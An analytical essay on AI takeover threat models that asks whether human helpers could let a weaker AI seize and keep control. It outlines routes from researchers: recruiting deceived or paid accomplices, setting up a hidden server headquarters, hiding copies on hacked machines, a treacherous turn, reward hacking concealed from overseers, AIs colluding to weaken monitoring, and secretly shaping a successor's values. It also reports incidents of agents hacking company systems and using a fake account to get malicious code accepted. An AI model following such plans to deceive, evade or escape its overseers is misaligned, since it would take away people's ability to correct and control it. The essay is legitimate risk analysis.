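# How human helpers change the AI capability needed for takeover

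## What a takeover requires and where people could do the work

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot take it back, whether or not anyone dies. The usual worry is about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system is software, so it has no body and cannot sign a lease or open a bank account in its own name. To take over the world, it would need something to act on its behalf in the physical and legal world.

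An AI attempting a takeover could act in the physical world through robots, weapons it designs itself, or people. A helper is any person whose work advances an AI's takeover, whatever the motive, such as a courier who carries a package or an accountant who registers a company. The substitution claim is that human help can replace a capability the AI lacks, which would let a weaker AI take over. If the claim is right, the danger starts before good robots arrive, and tests that measure only what a model can do alone will miss part of it. If it is wrong, humanity has some time while AIs still lack the means to do the physical work themselves.

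In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that an AI could steal cryptocurrency and use it to hire people. Patel objected that opening a bank account takes a physical person and that the financial system is full of delays and regulations. Shulman conceded that theft would not pay for a national military, but said it could enable "a set of illicit and quiet actions", such as contacting people electronically and hiring criminals under false appearances. This doesn't quite explain who opens the account, though presumably cryptocurrency avoids the need for one or a hired person does it. Many takeover arguments use people in this way, to fill gaps that look small next to the AI's other abilities.

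### What counts as a takeover

Writers have used "takeover" in slightly different ways. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in her 2022 Cold Takes essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, described it as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, used it as shorthand for total human disempowerment. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, pointed out that disempowerment could mean at least three things. AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people (domination), they might leave people unable to build decent lives (incapacitation), or humanity as a species might lose its influence over the decisions that shape civilization (disenfranchisement). Takeover as defined above is closest to disenfranchisement, with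 the added condition that people cannot undo it.

Policy documents mostly use the term "loss of control" instead of "takeover". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily that their control erodes. A takeover is an active loss of control. The report's definition of loss of control, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, is somewhat broader than takeover because it covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

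*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) rates current AI capabilities as insufficient for a loss of control, but notes growing evidence of abilities that could undermine control. Experts disagree about which combination or level of capabilities would be enough, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of this disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about human help, since an AI with willing human workers could need fewer capabilities of its own. The report's list of requirements already includes the ability to delegate tasks.

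### Seizing control and holding it

Seizing control means gaining enough power over humans that no government, company or army can stop the AI. Holding control means keeping power stations, chip factories and computers running afterwards. An AI could seize control and then fail to hold it. It could also be stopped after getting a long way toward seizing control. Shulman told Patel that even an AI that had subverted every safeguard on its own servers would still be vulnerable to people physically destroying them. That danger ends only when the AI has infrastructure that works without humans, or when it controls human society.

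A second possibility is that AI systems rule a human workforce instead of replacing it. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra describes self-sufficient AI as an AI population, with its machines, that could maintain and copy itself if every human died. AI systems would need this ability before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. But Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over, and keep robust control, while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

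The two phases call for different labor. Before the seizure, helpers have to work in secret or under a false story because discovery could bring a shutdown, and this favors small numbers. Upkeep afterward takes vastly more people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people now sustain the current AI population. An AI could hardly let that many people into a conspiracy, but it might not have to, because secrecy stops mattering after a successful seizure. The staff of a power station might keep working the same shifts, for wages or under threat.

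Bales gives a reason to think this arrangement has a limited range. An AI that is too weak cannot get power over people, and one that can do every task better than they can has little to gain from their work. He calls the range between these a Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. In a footnote, he adds the case that matters most for the substitution claim, in which an AI is strong in the respects that let it seize power but weak in others, so it still benefits from human labor. An example would be an AI that can plan better than any military staff but cannot replace an electrical transformer.

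It is also not obvious that such an AI would use force on its workers. Bales notes that people would retaliate against force, possibly with the help of other AI systems, and that trade may be a more efficient way to get their labor. Workers whom an AI needs also keep some leverage over it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that AI could weaken people's hold on the economy, culture and the state without any seizure of power, by slowly replacing human labor and thinking. If they are right that being needed is a source of influence, an AI that relies on human workers to hold power holds it less securely than one that doesn't need them.

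### The jobs and their substitutes

The work of a takeover divides roughly into five jobs. An AI with the right capability could do each job without people, and an AI without it could rely on a particular kind of human labor instead.

| Job | Capability that needs no people | Human labor that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work, such as moving goods, laboratory work and assembly | Cheap, dexterous robots | Gig workers, technicians, contractors |
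| Legal acts, such as opening accounts, signing leases and registering companies | Forged identities that survive checks | A person or company that lends its name and signature |
| Access to guarded places and systems | Hacking; for buildings, machines that can get inside | Employees, guards and system administrators |
| Upkeep of power and chips | Automated mines, power plants and chip factories | The people who already do these jobs |
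| Force | Autonomous weapons or engineered pathogens | Soldiers, police, militias, allied governments |

All five get easier if society has already handed them over to AI systems. In the scenario that Christiano considers most likely to end in catastrophe, AI systems already run warehouses, factories and data centers, operate robots, and would fight any war that broke out. An AI in that world has little need to recruit anyone, so human helpers matter most to an AI that acts earlier. Shulman described a similar strategy of waiting to Patel, but said an AI might not wait because developers could replace it with a newer model or people could uncover the plot during the delay.

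In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the legal scholar Joshua Krook points out that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) can hire a person to drive, lift things and meet other people face to face, and that the person also brings all five senses. He argues that this makes physical crime possible for relatively simple agents, before advanced robotics. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of scientists who do hands-on work, supports the idea that machines cannot yet take over such labor. The scientists regarded human adaptability as irreplaceable for tasks like meticulous pipetting and improvised repairs in the field. Hired people could therefore substitute for robots, but some of this work takes training, so an AI that needs laboratory work would have to find someone who already knows how to do it.

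Legal acts differ from the other jobs because a more intelligent AI still lacks the legal personhood they require. Krook notes that an agent can hire through online labor platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork only after a user has given it credit card details or a login, which makes that user its first human helper. A legal front is a person or company that supplies the name, account or signature an AI cannot lawfully supply itself. The alternative is fraud, which has to get past whatever identity checks a bank or landlord runs.

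Access is the requirement that AI systems currently come closest to meeting alone. According to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), a group of 1,200 OpenAI agents gained control over sensitive systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such hacking is less useful for getting into a locked building or a machine with no network connection, where an employee with a badge would still help. Agents have also tried social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) lists a case in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude used it during a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute had permitted.

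Upkeep is the largest job and the most ordinary. Cotra writes that AI systems without humans would have to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them just to keep running. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. People already do this work and need no persuading to continue. In *the hugging face attack surprised me*, Cotra describes a takeover that depends on their continuing to do it. A hidden group of agents inside an AI company brings newer models into the group and weakens the company's monitoring. Staff hand over more and more of their work, until the agents control the company and governments and militaries depend on its systems. On this path the agents might never recruit any people, because engineers and electricians would advance the takeover by doing their ordinary jobs.

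Force is the hardest job to fill through ordinary hiring, since a few gig workers cannot defeat an army. An AI would more likely rely on an existing armed group. Shulman reminded Patel that the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew the Aztec empire were local people, with the Spanish as a nucleus for groups that already resented it. He added that an AI which makes its allies' weapons more effective needs fewer allies, so greater capability can also make up for having fewer people.

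### Who the helpers would be

The first distinction among helpers is whether they know they are serving an AI's bid for control (witting) or not (unwitting). Criminal law makes a similar distinction based on knowledge of the crime. Krook distinguishes complicit workers from innocent agents, whom someone else uses to commit a crime without their knowing what they are involved in. A driver who knows the cargo is stolen but believes a human gang is paying would be complicit in a theft and still unwitting about the takeover. Krook also discusses workers who suspect something but choose not to ask, and whose wilful ignorance may be enough to make them guilty. Such workers would be useful to an AI because they have already decided not to investigate.

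Helpers also differ in motive. The main motives are pay, deception, coercion and conviction, and they can overlap, as when someone is well paid for a job but misled about its purpose. They require very different things of the AI. Coercion requires something to threaten people with. Shulman's examples, in the conversation with Patel, are a pathogen that could kill most of a country and enough stolen information to locate individual leaders. An AI that has either is already formidable. Conviction requires an AI to find people who would like it to rule, or to persuade others to want that. Shulman expects superhuman skill at argument to help, but he warns that "there's a lot of resistance to persuasion".

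Paying or deceiving helpers requires less AI capability than coercing them or winning their commitment. Markets for casual labor already exist, employers already give workers instructions without explaining the purpose, and ordinary swindlers deceive people without superhuman ability. Paid and deceived labor is therefore the fairest test of the claim that human helpers can substitute for AI capability. If a moderately capable AI could get the necessary work done this way, no assumptions about irresistible persuasion or mass blackmail are necessary. Otherwise, the claim depends on coerced or committed helpers, and the AI would need much of the capability that helpers were supposed to replace.

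### Three positions

On one view, superior technology makes helpers almost unnecessary. An AI far ahead of human science would design machines or weapons to do the physical work, and would need at most a few people for the first steps.

A second view is that human-level AI could take over if it had human helpers. Many copies of an AI no smarter than skilled professionals could earn money, recruit allies and use property held in those allies' names, so a takeover would not require a technological leap.

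Others think that depending on people slows or exposes a takeover. Helpers leak information, quit and make mistakes. An AI that must act through them faces interface friction, meaning the time, errors, refusals and checking involved in working through people.

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often a hired stranger notices something wrong and reports it, how much skilled work an AI can direct from a distance before errors pile up, and how many workers it needs. Cotra told Lee that once upkeep needs only thousands or hundreds of humans, a small number of "coerced people or willing defectors" becomes very important to takeover scenarios. Timing also matters. If robots or decisive weapons follow human-level AI within months, an AI would have little reason to take the risk of recruiting people, which almost settles the dispute in favor of the first position. If they take decades,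 any earlier takeover has to rely on human labor, and the dispute is between the other two positions.

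## The view that superior technology makes helpers almost unnecessary

### One pair of hands

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gave the best-known illustration of how little human help an advanced AI might need, in a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his scenario, a superintelligent AI with an internet connection designs proteins that work as tiny machine parts and orders the materials from commercial laboratories. One person receives the parcels and mixes the contents as instructed. This produces a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones until it has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things from individual atoms and molecules. Yudkowsky imagined the AI reaching this point within about a week of learning to design the proteins.

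The person in the middle could be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story", according to a passage quoted in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. This person would almost certainly be an unwitting helper. Finding one takes no superhuman ability. An AI could approach many people and would need only one to agree, although anyone who refused might report it.

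Counting only one helper is slightly misleading. Only one person in the scenario does anything unusual, but the laboratory staff who make the materials and the couriers who deliver them also advance the takeover by filling ordinary orders.

Yudkowsky keeps the human role so short because an AI could think much faster than people. At a million times human speed, it would experience that week as roughly 19,500 years. In 2023, a listener to the podcast Bankless objected that even Yudkowsky's doomsday scenario relied on humans to make the weapon. In the *Transcript*, Yudkowsky agrees that getting people to do things is probably the fastest way to begin. But he describes humans as "glacially slow" and expects the AI to want fast, reliable machinery of its own. Once people have helped to build the first nanofactories, he says, "you don't need the humans anymore".

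### Why a capable strategist would recruit few people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He named six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter on these superpowers, an ability counts as one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. An AI with the hacking superpower would be better at hacking than every intelligence agency and security company combined.

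An AI might not need all six capabilities at first, because it could use some to acquire others. One that excelled at AI research, for example, could give itself better social skills. This is a rival to the substitution claim. An AI that lacks a capability might borrow it from people or develop it itself, and developing it would often be more attractive to an AI that improves quickly.

In the covert preparation phase of Bostrom's takeover sequence, the AI hides its intentions and looks for ways to act outside the computer. It could hack into robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to do physical tasks for it, or earn money and buy services. Bostrom thought one easily influenced accomplice would probably be enough to complete this phase. Afterward the AI would build its own machinery and no longer need secrecy.

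Every additional accomplice before that point is another person who could expose the plan. Suppose each helper has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The plan would then stay secret about 37% of the time with 100 helpers, and almost never with 1,000. Real helpers differ a lot, and a courier who thinks a parcel holds laboratory supplies has little to expose. Still, an AI that could do a job equally well with a hacked robot or a hired technician would have a good reason to choose the robot if the hack was harder to notice.

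However, an AI with the social manipulation superpower would also be unusually good at choosing helpers and keeping them quiet, so the AI best able to manage a large human conspiracy would need it least. A weaker AI would need people more but be less skilled at handling them, and we can't infer from Bostrom's argument how many it would recruit.

Current AIs do not have this superpower. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, recounts an incident from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's model Mythos submitted malicious code to a public software project. When the maintainer objected, the model created a second account to vouch for the change, but the maintainer still rejected it. The trick was fairly crude, though one failure doesn't show that such attempts usually fail.

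*Superintelligence 8* also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, in which case an AI could have a far more powerful mind and still not be able to dominate us. His objection casts doubt on whether greater intelligence would give an AI superpowers at all. It does not refute the claim that an AI with superpowers could manage with few helpers, since Bostrom defines superpowers by how far they exceed what everyone else can do.

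### When people build the machines first

In another version of the view, the AI doesn't have to invent anything exotic because people have already built the robots and put AIs in charge of them. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes a world that has spent years introducing AI into trains, household robots and military vehicles. Accidents become rarer as the systems improve, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. But an AI might behave well while it is weak and strike once it is strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

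In a more detailed account, Greenblatt told Patel that he expects AIs to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. Those AIs would then build smarter AIs, which would do still better research. His median estimate is that this would produce four or five years' worth of AI progress in a single year. He thinks AIs that beat humans at every job would probably follow within a year of full automation.

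The takeover in his scenario results from reward hacking, where an AI gets a high score by cheating. Companies penalize the cheating they detect, but training still rewards whatever they miss. AIs learn to hide their cheating for longer and under closer scrutiny, sometimes by secretly gaining control of assets. Meanwhile, they take over the work of AI companies and develop technologies that people barely understand. Eventually, teams of superhuman AIs form a conspiracy. Another AI might warn people, but they might be unable to confirm the warning, or it might come too late because the conspiring AIs are already "using the robot army" and acting together worldwide.

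At that point, as in Christiano's scenario of AI-run factories and armies, the AIs would have little need to recruit anyone. People would already have helped on an enormous scale by manufacturing the robots and handing over the companies, though for their own reasons. Their work also wouldn't let a weaker AI take over, since the AIs in this scenario act only when they are already very capable. The scenario therefore gives little support to the substitution claim.

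Patel asked for the chance of an AI takeover of any kind by 2040, and Greenblatt answered "Maybe around 35 or 40%". This estimate covers every scenario, including ones that depend on human helpers, and he did not say how much of it comes from the robot army scenario. He also thinks that a takeover, if it happens, will quite likely result from some quirk the interview never mentioned. Greenblatt is well informed and takes the danger seriously, but we can't infer from his estimate how likely a takeover without helpers is.

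Patel doubted the story because he suspected that smaller disasters would come first, such as an AI killing 1,000 people to raise quarterly profits, and that society would then stop and fix the problem. Greenblatt thought this was possible, but he could also imagine the United States and China continuing because each feared the other, or companies removing the visible symptoms without fixing the cause.

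Patel also questioned why billions of AIs, including models from different companies, would join one conspiracy. Greenblatt replied that models inherit traits from earlier models whose output they train on. He said a Google DeepMind model remained "depressed" even after researchers filtered out every training example that looked like depression. Companies might also let their AIs share memories that people cannot read. This seems like a decent explanation of how AIs could become similar, but similar AIs need not act together. Patel still wasn't persuaded that takeover was very likely.

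The disagreement about collusion also affects whether a takeover would need human help. If the AIs running other companies' robots refuse to join, much of the robot army would oppose the takeover. The AI attempting it would again be short of labor and might have to look for human allies.

Greenblatt mentioned a route that needs fewer AIs to cooperate. The AIs responsible for aligning the next model could secretly give it values that lead to a takeover later. This early step happens entirely inside an AI company's computers, so it requires no physical labor beyond keeping those computers running.

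### What a fast transition does to the substitution claim

Human helpers make an earlier takeover possible only if there is a period when an AI could succeed with them but not without them. The length of this period depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose it would last five years at today's pace. If AI progress were five times as fast, and the AI's physical tools kept up, it would last one year. Someone who ignored human helpers would then be off by only about a year in estimating when the danger starts. I think this is the main reason people who expect very fast progress can say so little about recruitment.

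Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument about numbers in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. Companies can copy a trained model almost instantly, so if an AI were smart enough to take over with a million copies, those copies would soon exist. An AI short of planners or programmers would therefore copy itself instead of hiring people. For physical work, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to use human infrastructure, including existing robots and laboratories, until it has built something better.

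But fast progress also gives an AI a reason to hurry. Shulman points out that developers could replace a waiting AI with a newer model, and this risk is greater when new models arrive every few months. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals could still wait for the robots, but one that expected them to have different goals might have only a short time to act. It might then accept the risk of using human helpers, even though machines would make them unnecessary a year later.

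It is also quite uncertain whether physical tools would keep up. Greenblatt's estimate of four or five years of progress in one year is for AI, and factories may take longer to build than software takes to improve. If AI speeds up its own improvement fivefold but robots arrive only slightly sooner, a highly capable AI could spend years without enough robots to do its physical work.

### Technologies nobody has built

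Many people find this view hard to accept because it relies on technologies that nobody has shown to be feasible. David Hoffman, a Bankless host, told Yudkowsky that his argument depended on "technology that we don't have today". Yudkowsky replied that it depends on the AI being able to invent the technology. He said humans came to dominate other animals by inventing things that did not exist before, not by making clever use of grass and trees. He cited *Nanosystems*, a book by the engineer Eric Drexler, as evidence that nanofactories are possible. The book is a theoretical analysis, which is much weaker evidence than a working nanofactory would be.

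MIRI itself wanted scenarios that relied less on such inventions, and its *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked for routes plausible with technology "normal scientists would expect in the next 15 years". One commenter responded with a parody in which an AI in 1920 takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone. A modern spreadsheet would seem like an overwhelming advantage in 1920 if only one party had it, but the technology needed to build the AI would also let everyone else have spreadsheets. The parody shows how much these scenarios depend on the AI's lead over everyone else, though it doesn't show that an AI could never get far ahead.

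Yudkowsky's defenders can point to protein folding. In 2008 he thought predicting protein structures was probably the hardest step in his scenario. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is nowhere near a superintelligence, has since become good at it, so skeptics who thought that step was out of reach were wrong. However, AlphaFold learned from a large database of known proteins, and no comparable database exists for molecular factories. An AI might therefore need years of experiments to design one, and people or robots would have to carry them out. Without good laboratory robots, the AI would have to recruit a staff of technicians instead of a single person to mix materials.

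The most general reply is that AI could do years of research very quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a century of technological progress happening in a decade. They discuss a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" separately, which seems right to me because inventing a machine and producing it in quantity are different problems.

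I find this reply more convincing for software than for nanofactories. Greenblatt expects AI research to speed up partly because its results are easy to check. A researcher trying to train a model twice as fast can measure partial progress toward that goal. Chemistry and robotics often give slower feedback, since someone has to make the material or wait for the part to break. A much smarter AI would probably need fewer experiments than human scientists, but nobody knows how many fewer.

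The late version mostly avoids this problem because it needs many capable robots, not a new kind of manufacturing. Its weak point is the assumption that people will keep building robots and giving AIs control of them, even after serious incidents. An AI that could plan a takeover before either nanofactories or the robots existed would need human help with far more than mixing the contents of a few parcels.

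## The view that human-level AI with human helpers is enough

### Karnofsky's argument

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat humanity without inventing nanofactories or becoming much smarter than people. He took the usual case about superintelligence seriously but thought the danger didn't depend on it. So he supposed that AIs had roughly the abilities of skilled humans, and that for some reason they all wanted to overthrow humanity and would cooperate to do it. Then he asked whether they would win. His argument runs roughly as follows:

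1. Developers build an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. The computing power that trained this AI can also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.
3. The copies earn money online, for example by trading or doing research, and spend it on hardware for more copies.
4. They win human allies through deception, threats, or a sincere promise to treat them well once AIs are in charge.
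5. The allies rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters", where AIs can work without fear of shutdown. Because the site officially belongs to humans, the authorities have trouble recognizing the danger.
6. From there, AIs develop weapons, build robots and break into computers around the world until they can overpower everyone else.

The claims about the remote worker, the copies and the online income concern AI ability and numbers. They involve human helpers only in minor ways, such as when a bank requires a person behind an account. The steps about allies and property depend almost entirely on helpers. The military step might not need helpers if AIs already operate a country's drones, but it would if the AIs had to make a deal with a government that has an army.

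Karnofsky's scenario includes the headquarters because people could otherwise shut down the few known data centers that house most of the AIs. A site of their own would give the AIs time to arm themselves until governments hesitated to attack, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries. He also described how AIs could manage without human allies, by exploiting security holes to secretly use a company's servers as the headquarters while making them look busy with ordinary work. But the company could still switch those servers off, so property in an ally's name would be safer for the AIs.

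He also considered a world that deliberately runs very few human-level AIs. Helpers matter much more there, because the AI has no large population of copies until people rent servers to run them. In his scenario, a single AI hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few people and starts earning money. The people rent more servers to run more copies, which earn more money. To an outsider, this could look like a small firm renting computers to trade stocks.

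### How many copies there would be

Karnofsky based his population figure on Cotra's estimates of the computation that human-level AI would require. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. When a reader asked what would happen if the developer had spent its whole budget on training, Karnofsky replied that a model this valuable would probably attract at least as much money again.

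These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Karnofsky was imagining an AI built around 2036 and actual training runs have been far smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest run it then knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one two-thousandth of what Karnofsky assumed. If each copy needed as much computation to run as he assumed, that amount would support about 160,000 copies for a year. Others have since made the same calculation with newer assumptions. *Counting AGIs* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects the hardware that trains a powerful model to run "millions of instances of it", each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

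The chips that companies buy to serve customers are a better guide to how many AIs could soon be running. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 to 171 million running at once. Karnofsky's total therefore looks reasonable, although the reasoning he used to reach it turned out to be wrong. He also assumed that one developer would run all the copies of one model. The agents in the new estimate would belong to many companies and work for millions of customers, so a misaligned AI would command most of them only if different models joined its takeover attempt.

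The remote-worker premise isn't yet true. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch tested six leading models in November 2026 on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. An AI could still be dangerous if it were worse than an employee at some things but much better at others, such as hacking.

Adding more AI workers may help less than their number suggests. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and put the results back together. Copies of an AI have an advantage in doing this because they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly, but they also share their blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced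 quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Similarly, millions of copies of one model could devise a takeover plan containing a mistake that none of them notices.

### Power through other people

The philosopher Toby Ord had already argued that an AI wouldn't need robots to take over if it could "entice or coerce people to do its physical bidding". In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, he noted that the most damaging people in history were not the strongest. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to get millions of others to do their fighting, and an AI without a body can use words too.

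This is a good answer to the claim that software is harmless because it has no body, but it is weaker evidence that human-level AI would be enough. Many people have wanted to rule the world, and almost none came close, even though they had human intelligence and human bodies. The few who did rose through institutions or armies, and their followers could see whom they were following. To match them, an AI would probably need either exceptional political skill or a human figurehead.

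Ord also described a route in which an AI hides thousands of copies of itself online, takes over millions of insecure computers, steals money from their owners' bank accounts, and then pays or blackmails people. Human criminals have already done each of these things. At this point, he wrote, the AI would have the power of a well-resourced criminal underworld, which is a long way from ruling the world. Two of the ways he listed to go further rely on people, since the AI would manipulate the leaders of major powers or have helpers use weapons of mass destruction. The others depend on the AI multiplying, improving itself or inventing new technology, so human help explains the early part of Ord's route more convincingly than the end.

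*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots only modestly better than today's would be enough to complete a takeover if a very good strategist directed them. The title contrasts the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment while technicians saw normal readings on their screens, with Skynet, the robot-building AI of the *Terminator* films. Before the final attack in the post's scenario, an AI adviser gains control of its own company by giving good advice, secretly installs copies of itself in rival companies' systems, and encourages everyone to automate their economies and armies.

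In *Domination*, Butterick uses the term "Skynet fallacy" for the idea that an AI would spend its resources manufacturing humanoid soldiers when simpler and cheaper methods exist. Paying people to do physical work could be one of those methods.

However, the AI in *Stuxnet, not Skynet* is vastly superhuman. The scenario reduces the technology a takeover needs, but not the intelligence. Robots also do most of the physical work in the end, because the AI doesn't want to inherit an economy that stops when its human workers die. Humans help by building and buying the robots for ordinary commercial reasons.

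Ordinary weapons may also be harder to use than the post suggests. One commenter claimed that any competent virologist could make a highly lethal virus that resists vaccines. Another replied that virologists can't do this quickly or with confidence, because biology is full of surprises that show up only in testing. If the second commenter is right, even a familiar weapon could require technicians and a long series of experiments, as a molecular factory would.

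### What helpers replace and what they add

A route to takeover might require capabilities such as strategic planning, hacking, moving equipment and signing contracts. An AI working alone must have all of them. If a human helper moves the equipment, the AI no longer needs that capability, but it now needs to find the helper, pay or otherwise motivate them, give them usable directions, and have some reason to trust the result.

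The substitution claim is true for a given route if an AI could have everything on the revised list without having everything on the original one. For physical work, substitution brings takeover closer in time only if AIs learn to manage people before anyone builds good robots.

The claim is plausible for physical work because an AI with human helpers mostly needs to handle language and money, which AIs do well, and no longer needs machinery, which it may not have. Krook notes that a platform called RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. The claim is much less plausible where getting people to help is as hard as doing the task without them. An AI that lacks the skill to hack a bank might try to recruit a bank employee instead, but persuading that employee to betray the bank could take just as much skill.

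Human helpers also make a takeover possible only when the AI has everything else a takeover requires. An AI that plans badly gains little from a thousand helpers. People could do the planning too, but if a person chooses the strategy and the AI carries it out, this starts to look like a human seizing power with an AI as a tool.

### Fitting out a server site

Karnofsky's headquarters is a useful test because an AI could not fit out a building over the internet alone. A modest site might have computing power equal to 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch lists an Anthropic and Amazon data center in New Carlisle, the largest it knew of at the time, as equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. It puts that data center's capital cost at $35 billion and its power at 1.1 gigawatts. At the same ratios, the modest site would cost about $50 million and draw about 1.6 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand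 American homes.

| Task | What the AI needs without helpers | What it needs with helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Raising $50 million | Skill at trading or theft, and a way to hold the money | The same skill, and someone to hold the money |
| Leasing the building and ordering power | A false identity that survives checks | A person or company willing to sign, and a believable business |
| Buying the chips | A seller who never asks to meet the customer | A buyer who can deal with sellers and take delivery |
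| Installing servers, power and cooling | Robots that can lift, wire and plumb in an ordinary building | Electricians and technicians, clear instructions, and a way to check their work |
| Repairing faults | Robots on site and a stock of parts | Someone on call who keeps coming back |
| Avoiding discovery | Machinery and deliveries that attract no attention | A story that satisfies everyone involved |

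The AI needs money with or without human helpers. Getting it may not be the hardest part, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Human help lowers the required AI capability most in installation and repair. Robots that could do this work in an unfamiliar building would be a major advance, while electricians are available now and don't usually ask what a customer's computers will be used for.

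Getting the chips could be slow even with a willing buyer. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than the supply of hardware, so a small, unknown firm would be competing with some of the richest companies in the world. But people do obtain chips in secret. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, which is 60 times the budget of this site. Those smugglers served human buyers, and their business was large enough to show up in the trade data.

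This example is somewhat favorable to the substitution claim. An AI can check a technician's work remotely, because a server responds over the network only if it is installed correctly. The AI would find it harder to tell whether a hired chemist had followed a procedure properly.

The finished site would also be much smaller than Karnofsky's argument might suggest. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) divides an estimate of the text OpenAI's models produced each day by the amount needed to match one person's daily work. The result is about 7 million digital workers on hardware equivalent to 480,000 H100s, counting only tasks that AIs could already do. At about 15 workers per chip, the small site would hold roughly 15,000, a formidable staff for a criminal organization but a tiny fraction of humanity.

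Running 300 million AIs at that rate would take about 20 million H100s, or nearly 30 data centers the size of New Carlisle. The estimate is very rough, with a range from 400,000 workers to 300 million. Even at the top of the range, 300 million AIs would need a site about two-thirds the size of New Carlisle, which is too large to pass off as a small trading firm. Karnofsky suggested that a huge AI population might fit in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. This could become true, since Epoch finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. For now, most of a large AI population would have to stay on servers that companies own and can switch off, and only a small part could take refuge at the headquarters.

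### Whether hired help grows as fast as software

An AI with ten times as many copies would not necessarily have ten times as many drivers and electricians. A new copy of a model knows everything the old one did, whereas each new helper is a stranger with other commitments who has to learn the job and might tell someone about the operation.

Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). A covert group of ten helpers that grew at the same rate would have nearly 1,000 members after three years, far too many to keep a secret reliably. A business operating openly can easily hire a thousand people, but it then needs a cover story that convinces them, their managers and the tax authorities.

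Extra copies help with some of this. An AI could assign ten copies to every helper, so that each person always had an attentive supervisor who never forgot a detail. Supervising a hundred helpers would occupy only 1,000 of the small site's 15,000 digital workers, so the AI would have enough supervisors but would lack suitable people and time. If human work accounts for a fifth of the time a project takes, and people can't go any faster, even unlimited AI copies can speed the project up at most fivefold. Trammell makes a similar point that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to make each improvement and test it before starting on the next.

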